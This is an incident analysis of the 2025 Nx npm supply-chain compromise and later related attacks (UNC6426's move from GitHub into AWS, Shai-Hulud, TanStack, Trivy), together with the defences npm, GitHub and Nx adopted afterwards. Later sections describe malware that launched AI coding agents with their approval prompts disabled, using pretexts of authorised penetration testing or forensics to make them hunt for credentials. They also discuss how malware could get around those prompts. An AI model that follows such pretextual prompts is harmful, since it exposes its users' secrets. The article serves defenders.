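Google Cloud describes a breach at a company it doesn't name. An employee's code editor installed the malicious nx package through the Nx Console extension, and the malware posted the employee's GitHub token in a public repository. Later that day, someone used the token to get into the company's GitHub account.

Two days after the infection, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub projects. Google uses "UNC" labels for activity it hasn't yet tied to a known group. UNC6426 extracted secrets from the company's automated jobs with Nord Stream, which Malpedia's *UNC6426* describes as a legitimate open-source tool, and so obtained the credentials of a service account, an account meant for software.

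UNC6426 used the service account to move from GitHub into the company's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The company had connected the two through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service accept another's proof of identity. GitHub jobs that update something on AWS receive temporary credentials, so the company doesn't have to store a permanent password. This is safer than a stored password if the jobs can do only what their work requires. However, the role that AWS gave to GitHub jobs could also create new roles, including administrators. UNC6426 used it to make itself an administrator role less than 72 hours after the malware had run on the employee's machine.

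With administrator access, UNC6426 copied files from the company's cloud storage, decrypted application keys, and shut down production servers and databases. It also renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories to match the second wave's naming style and made them public. The company noticed the intrusion three days after the infection and quickly removed the attackers' access.

Google Cloud withholds the dates to protect the company, but details of the malware narrow them down. It used the Linux file-search prompt and a repository name ending in "-1", both of which Wiz traces to the final malicious versions of nx. Those versions were available from 00:37 to 02:44 UTC on 27 August, so the destruction probably took place around 30 August. GitHub revoked the stolen tokens in bulk at about the same time. By then UNC6426 had its own administrator role on AWS, and revoking the employee's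 token would not have removed that role.

A token limited to particular repositories would have given the attackers less to explore, and an alert about the leaked token could have prompted the company to revoke it on the first day. The company's most damaging mistake was allowing the role to create administrators, which let the attackers turn their GitHub access into control of AWS.

Google Cloud's executive summary attributes more to AI than the case study supports. The summary says the attackers used language models to automate the theft of credentials and to get from the developer's machine to full control of the cloud. The case study mentions a model only in the attempted file search, and none of the later steps used that search's results.

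### Who was responsible

It isn't clear whether UNC6426 also attacked Nx. Google Cloud attributes the attack on Nx to an "unknown threat group" and is inconsistent about who first entered the company's GitHub account. Its text names the same unknown group, but its diagram names UNC6426. UNC6426 may be a separate group that picked up a token anyone could have downloaded, or it may be the same group, whose early and late activity Google couldn't connect. The way UNC6426 renamed the repositories is only weak evidence linking it to the second wave, because the pattern was public by 28 August and easy to copy. At the time, *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*, an article on DevOps.com, also left open whether the same attacker was behind both waves.

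The stolen credentials probably also contributed to a larger attack. On 15 September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared in malicious versions of many popular npm packages. When it found an npm token on an infected machine, it used the token to publish infected versions of the token owner's packages. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) concludes that this attack followed directly from the Nx leaks, because the first infected packages included some from known victims of the Nx attack. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) states that the worm's operator used npm tokens from the Nx leaks, and suspects that the operator also used leaked GitHub tokens to obtain more. This is good evidence that someone reused the credentials, but the credentials had been public, so it doesn't identify who first stole them.

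The only arrests that might relate to the Nx attack also lack an established link to it. In August 2026, Australian police arrested two men whom KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes as suspected members of TeamPCP, a group it associates with Shai-Hulud. StepSecurity blames TeamPCP for a May 2026 theft of GitHub's internal code, which it discusses alongside that month's malicious release of Nx Console. KrebsOnSecurity dates the group's rise to late 2025 and does not connect the two men with UNC6426 or the August 2025 attack on Nx. Even if TeamPCP ran the first version of Shai-Hulud, that would not show that it attacked Nx, because anyone could have taken the Nx victims' tokens from the public repositories.

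## What Nx, GitHub and the makers of AI tools changed

### Publishing without a stored token

After the attack, Nx stopped keeping an npm publishing token on GitHub and switched to trusted publishing, which npm had introduced in July 2025. Under trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may release a package. Each time that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed, short-lived credential through OpenID Connect, and npm checks the credential against the maintainer's settings. There is no long-lived token for an intruder to steal and use two days later, as the attackers did with Nx's.

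Trusted publishing alone might not have stopped the attack. The settings described in npm's *Trusted publishers* documentation include the repository and the workflow file but not the branch, and the Nx attacker had started the real publishing workflow, in the real repository, from a branch with an altered script. npm now refuses credentials from jobs triggered by `pull_request_target`, but the attacker used that trigger only to reach the publishing workflow, which then ran as a manual release.

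Strumpflohner writes that Nx now requires a person to approve every release of its packages with two-factor authentication, so control of the workflow is no longer enough to publish.

In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries whose releases did not require that approval. Hsu describes how they exploited a pull_request_target workflow, planted files in a cache that TanStack's jobs shared, and extracted the short-lived publishing credential from a running job. They released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. npm's documentation says that such credentials "cannot be extracted or reused", but someone who controls the job can extract and use them before they expire.

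Maintainers can also leave token-based publishing enabled by accident. After a maintainer sets up trusted publishing for a package, npm still accepts ordinary tokens unless the maintainer separately disallows them.

*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains a different flaw, found by researchers at Bloom Security. Until a repository had published its first release, npm identified it by name and ignored the permanent number GitHub assigns. If the owner renamed or deleted the repository before then, a stranger could register the old name and gain its right to publish. Bloom estimated that the affected packages had more than 10 million downloads in total, according to Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026).

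Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026. Since 2 October, a new trusted publishing configuration expires after 48 hours unless someone uses it to publish a release. The first release ties the configuration to the permanent number. The flaw should not have affected packages that Nx was already releasing from its own repository.

### Why provenance did not block the fake packages

Nx's team knew from the missing provenance that the malicious versions came from outside its release workflow, but npm had no reason to treat the omission as an error because provenance is optional. npm still doesn't generate it for packages built in private repositories or on CircleCI, a rival to GitHub Actions. To stop the attack, npm would have had to detect that recent versions of nx had provenance and reject a new one without it.

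Strumpflohner writes that Nx and the Nx Console extension now verify provenance whenever they run the latest version of Nx. If this check had existed in August 2025 and had run before installation, it would probably have protected the people whose machines the extension infected.

Checking provenance would not catch malware built by the genuine workflow. The TanStack packages carried valid provenance, and Hsu writes that users could not tell them from legitimate releases. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports the same of ten malicious versions of another package in August. Provenance records which process built a package, and that record can be accurate even if an intruder controlled the process. VentureBeat therefore recommends that two people approve each release of any package with more than 10,000 weekly downloads.

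### Workflows that outsiders can start

GitHub has closed the route the attacker probably used, which was a copy of the flawed title check on an older branch. In *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub announced that, from 8 December 2025, a pull_request_target workflow would always come from the repository's default branch. If Nx is right about how the attacker reached the flaw, its original fix would have worked under this rule.

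The rule doesn't help while a flawed workflow is on the default branch, and Nx's was there for 23 hours. In its announcement, GitHub advised owners to make their workflows' default permissions read-only, but it didn't change the write access that made Nx's flaw so useful to the attacker.

In June 2026, GitHub changed checkout, the standard component that copies a repository's code into a job, so that by default it no longer fetches code from an outsider's pull request into a pull_request_target job (GitHub, 2026). This blocks a common form of attack but not the one against Nx, where the commands were in the pull request's title and the job didn't need to fetch any code. A second change from the same month is more relevant. According to GitHub, owners can now ban particular triggers or limit who may start workflows. Owners have to turn these limits on, but either one could have kept the attacker's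 pull request from running anything.

Nx also now requires approval for workflow runs from everyone outside the organisation, not just first-time contributors. But Strumpflohner notes that pull_request_target bypasses the normal restrictions on outsiders' workflows, so this change probably wouldn't have stopped the title check from running.

### What a stolen npm token can still do

GitHub, which owns npm, also limited the damage from stolen npm tokens by giving new tokens a maximum life of 90 days (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025). Previously, there was no limit. The change wouldn't have protected Nx, because the attackers used its token after two days.

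The change to logins would have mattered more to Nx's users. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced that logging in to npm would give developers a two-hour session, with a second factor required for publishing. The npm login tokens that telemetry.js copied in August 2025 lasted much longer. A thief who copied a login token today would have little time to use it and would still need the second factor to publish.

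Automated releases remain an exception because a maintainer can create a token that bypasses two-factor authentication. When GitHub retired the older "classic" tokens, its *npm security update* (2025) suggested considering this option for automated jobs. As of September 2026, someone who stole a bypass token could still publish directly to npm, much as the Nx attackers did.

GitHub is gradually restricting npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. Since the end of July, these tokens have not been able to create other tokens, add maintainers or change trusted publishing settings, as GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains. GitHub aims to end direct publishing with them in January 2027. They will then only be able to "stage" a release, which means submitting it for a maintainer to approve with a second factor.

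Projects can already choose to work this way. Staged publishing arrived in May 2026. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that maintainers can approve a staged release only after npm has scanned it for malware. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) announces tokens that cannot publish directly, but warns that they can still move the labels that point to particular versions of a package. The "latest" label determines which version npm installs by default, so someone who stole a token might be able to send users back to an old version with a known flaw.

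### Install scripts and waiting periods

Until July 2026, npm ran the install scripts of every package it downloaded. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 would run them only if the project explicitly allowed them. The attack's telemetry.js was a postinstall script, so under the new default an ordinary installation would have downloaded it without running it.

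The protection has limits, because developers can keep using older versions of npm, and projects will approve scripts for packages that need them. Attackers can also put malicious code in the main part of a package, where it runs when someone uses the package. Three months after version 12 came out, a malicious release of the tensorlake package still relied on a preinstall script, which suggests the attackers expected many machines to run it.

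Another defence is to wait before installing new releases. Robert writes in a personal blog that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has imposed a 24-hour delay by default since April 2026. npm has offered a delay since February but leaves it off by default. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days, except for security fixes. All 19 malicious Nx releases were up for less than 12 hours, so even a 24-hour delay would have outlasted them. But a delay only helps if somebody finds the malware before it ends, and the Nx malware was found partly because users installed it and complained.

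The package manager also has to support the delay. The Nx contributor whose credentials attackers stole in May 2026 had been working in a project set to wait seven days before installing new releases. Hsu explains that the project used a version of pnpm too old to support the setting, so pnpm ignored it without a warning. Pnpm installed a malicious TanStack package 77 minutes after its release.

### GitHub tokens on developers' machines

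The TanStack malware took the contributor's login token for GitHub's command-line program, the same kind of token that telemetry.js had stolen from Nx's users nine months earlier. Nx had recognised the problem after the first attack, and its staff were supposed to run the program through a password manager, which supplies the token only when needed. This contributor hadn't done so, and Nx had no way to check whether its staff did.

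Nx required a second person's approval to publish its main packages but had overlooked the Nx Console extension, so the attacker could publish a malicious version without it on 18 May. A maintainer noticed the release because Microsoft's extension marketplace sent a routine email about it. The malicious version was available there for about 17 minutes and on Open VSX, another marketplace, for 36.

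The marketplaces recorded 28 installations and 41 downloads, while Nx's telemetry recorded about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. Hsu suggests that the marketplace figures may not include automatic updates. GitHub may have been one of the victims. *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub lost about 3,800 internal repositories after a malicious VS Code extension infected an employee's device. GitHub didn't name the extension, but Nx's chief executive said that Nx was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of the malicious release.

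Nx now requires approval for Nx Console releases and has banned direct use of GitHub's command-line program on developers' machines. These changes address the weaknesses that the attacker used, but Nx made them only after an attack on Nx Console, which the original repairs had missed.

GitHub has made leaked tokens easier to revoke. In August 2025, revoking most of the tokens stolen from Nx's users took about three days. GitHub's revocation service, which lets people report tokens they find in public, covered only personal access tokens at the time. In March 2026, GitHub extended it to OAuth tokens, the type its command-line program normally uses. A security company that found thousands of these in public repositories could now submit them itself.

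Attackers have also adapted to token revocation. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes malware that keeps checking whether a stolen GitHub token still works. If the victim revokes the token, the malware runs further code from the attacker, probably to destroy data. Victims would need to deal with the infected machine before revoking the token.

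### Why approval prompts could not stop the malware

Anthropic, Google and Amazon do not seem to have announced any changes to their AI coding tools in response to the Nx attack. Changing the permission-skipping flags alone would not have solved the problem.

Approval prompts protect users from an agent that misunderstands a request or obeys hostile instructions in a file. They are designed for a user who started the agent and is there to answer. In this attack, telemetry.js started the agent with the user's access to the machine and used flags to turn the prompts off. Malware running as the user can generally switch off any protection the user can, so if the flags hadn't existed, it might have edited the tool's settings or sent the keystrokes that approve each step.

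A stronger control has to be one that users can't override. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, for example, let an organisation's administrators disable the flags centrally. The main types of control would have affected the Nx script differently.

| Control | Effect on the AI search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator setting that disables the flag | Would probably have stopped it, since nobody was there to approve the steps | Covers only machines that an organisation manages |
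| Sandbox that restricts the tool's access to the system | Would have stopped it if the sandbox hid the user's other files or blocked writing to /tmp | Fails if malware can start the tool outside the sandbox |
| Limit to the current folder | Did spoil some searches | May not cover every command; Gemini still searched widely with "find" in McCarty's test |
| Automated approval by a model | Uncertain, because listing files can look harmless | Fails if malware can turn it off with a flag |

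None of these controls would have protected the GitHub and npm tokens, which telemetry.js took with ordinary code. Sandboxing the package installation itself could have protected them, if the sandbox had blocked the script's access to the user's credentials.

Because prevention is difficult, some of the advice to defenders is about detection. Google Cloud recommends monitoring AI tools the same way as administrative command-line tools, which are also legitimate programs that intruders misuse. In the Nx attack, defenders could have watched for npm starting an AI tool with its approvals turned off, which few ordinary installations would do.

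Semgrep used the logs that Claude Code keeps on the user's machine as evidence of the attack. These logs can preserve the malicious prompt after the malware has finished, although malware with the user's access could delete them. Cyber Security News' *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy with Malicious AI Prompts*, which covers a later attack, advises checking both AI logs and shell history. Shell history is less useful because it normally records what a user types in a terminal, not what another program starts in the background.

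### Later malware and AI tools

That later attack, in February 2026, is the closest parallel to Nx. According to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*, attackers added malicious code to two versions of an editor extension for Trivy, a program that looks for security flaws. The code called five AI tools: Claude, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot CLI and Kiro CLI. NIST's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists only version 1.8.12.

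The attackers again started the tools in permissive modes and gave them a cover story. Plushcap's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, a summary of Socket's research, says the prompt presented the work as a forensic investigation. One of the Nx prompts had similarly presented its task as authorised penetration testing.

But the Trivy attackers asked the AI tools to do much more than list files. Their code told the agents to inspect the system themselves and potentially to upload what they found to a new GitHub repository. The theft could fail if a model refused or a tool didn't work.

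Researchers found no public repositories containing data from the Trivy attack, compared with more than a thousand from the Nx attack. This difference doesn't measure how well the AI worked, because fewer people may have installed the Trivy extension, which the marketplace removed by 28 February, and stolen data could have gone somewhere researchers didn't see. Still, no public evidence shows that giving the agents a larger role produced a better result for the attackers.

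The Shai-Hulud worm, which first spread in September 2025, shows that attackers can search widely for secrets without using an AI model. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found a variant in August 2026 that checks 469 locations for credentials, up from 189 in earlier variants. A fixed list misses secrets in unexpected places, but it works without an AI account and avoids the risk that a model will refuse to search. It also covers much of what the Nx attackers wanted the AI tools to find, such as configuration files.

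Some of the 469 locations are settings files for AI tools, which can contain keys for the services the tools connect to. The tensorlake malware of October 2026 stole such files from users of Claude, Cursor and other AI products. It also wrote a Claude Code settings file into the repositories it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened the project in Claude Code. Unlike the search by telemetry.js, this did not depend on a model carrying out a request.
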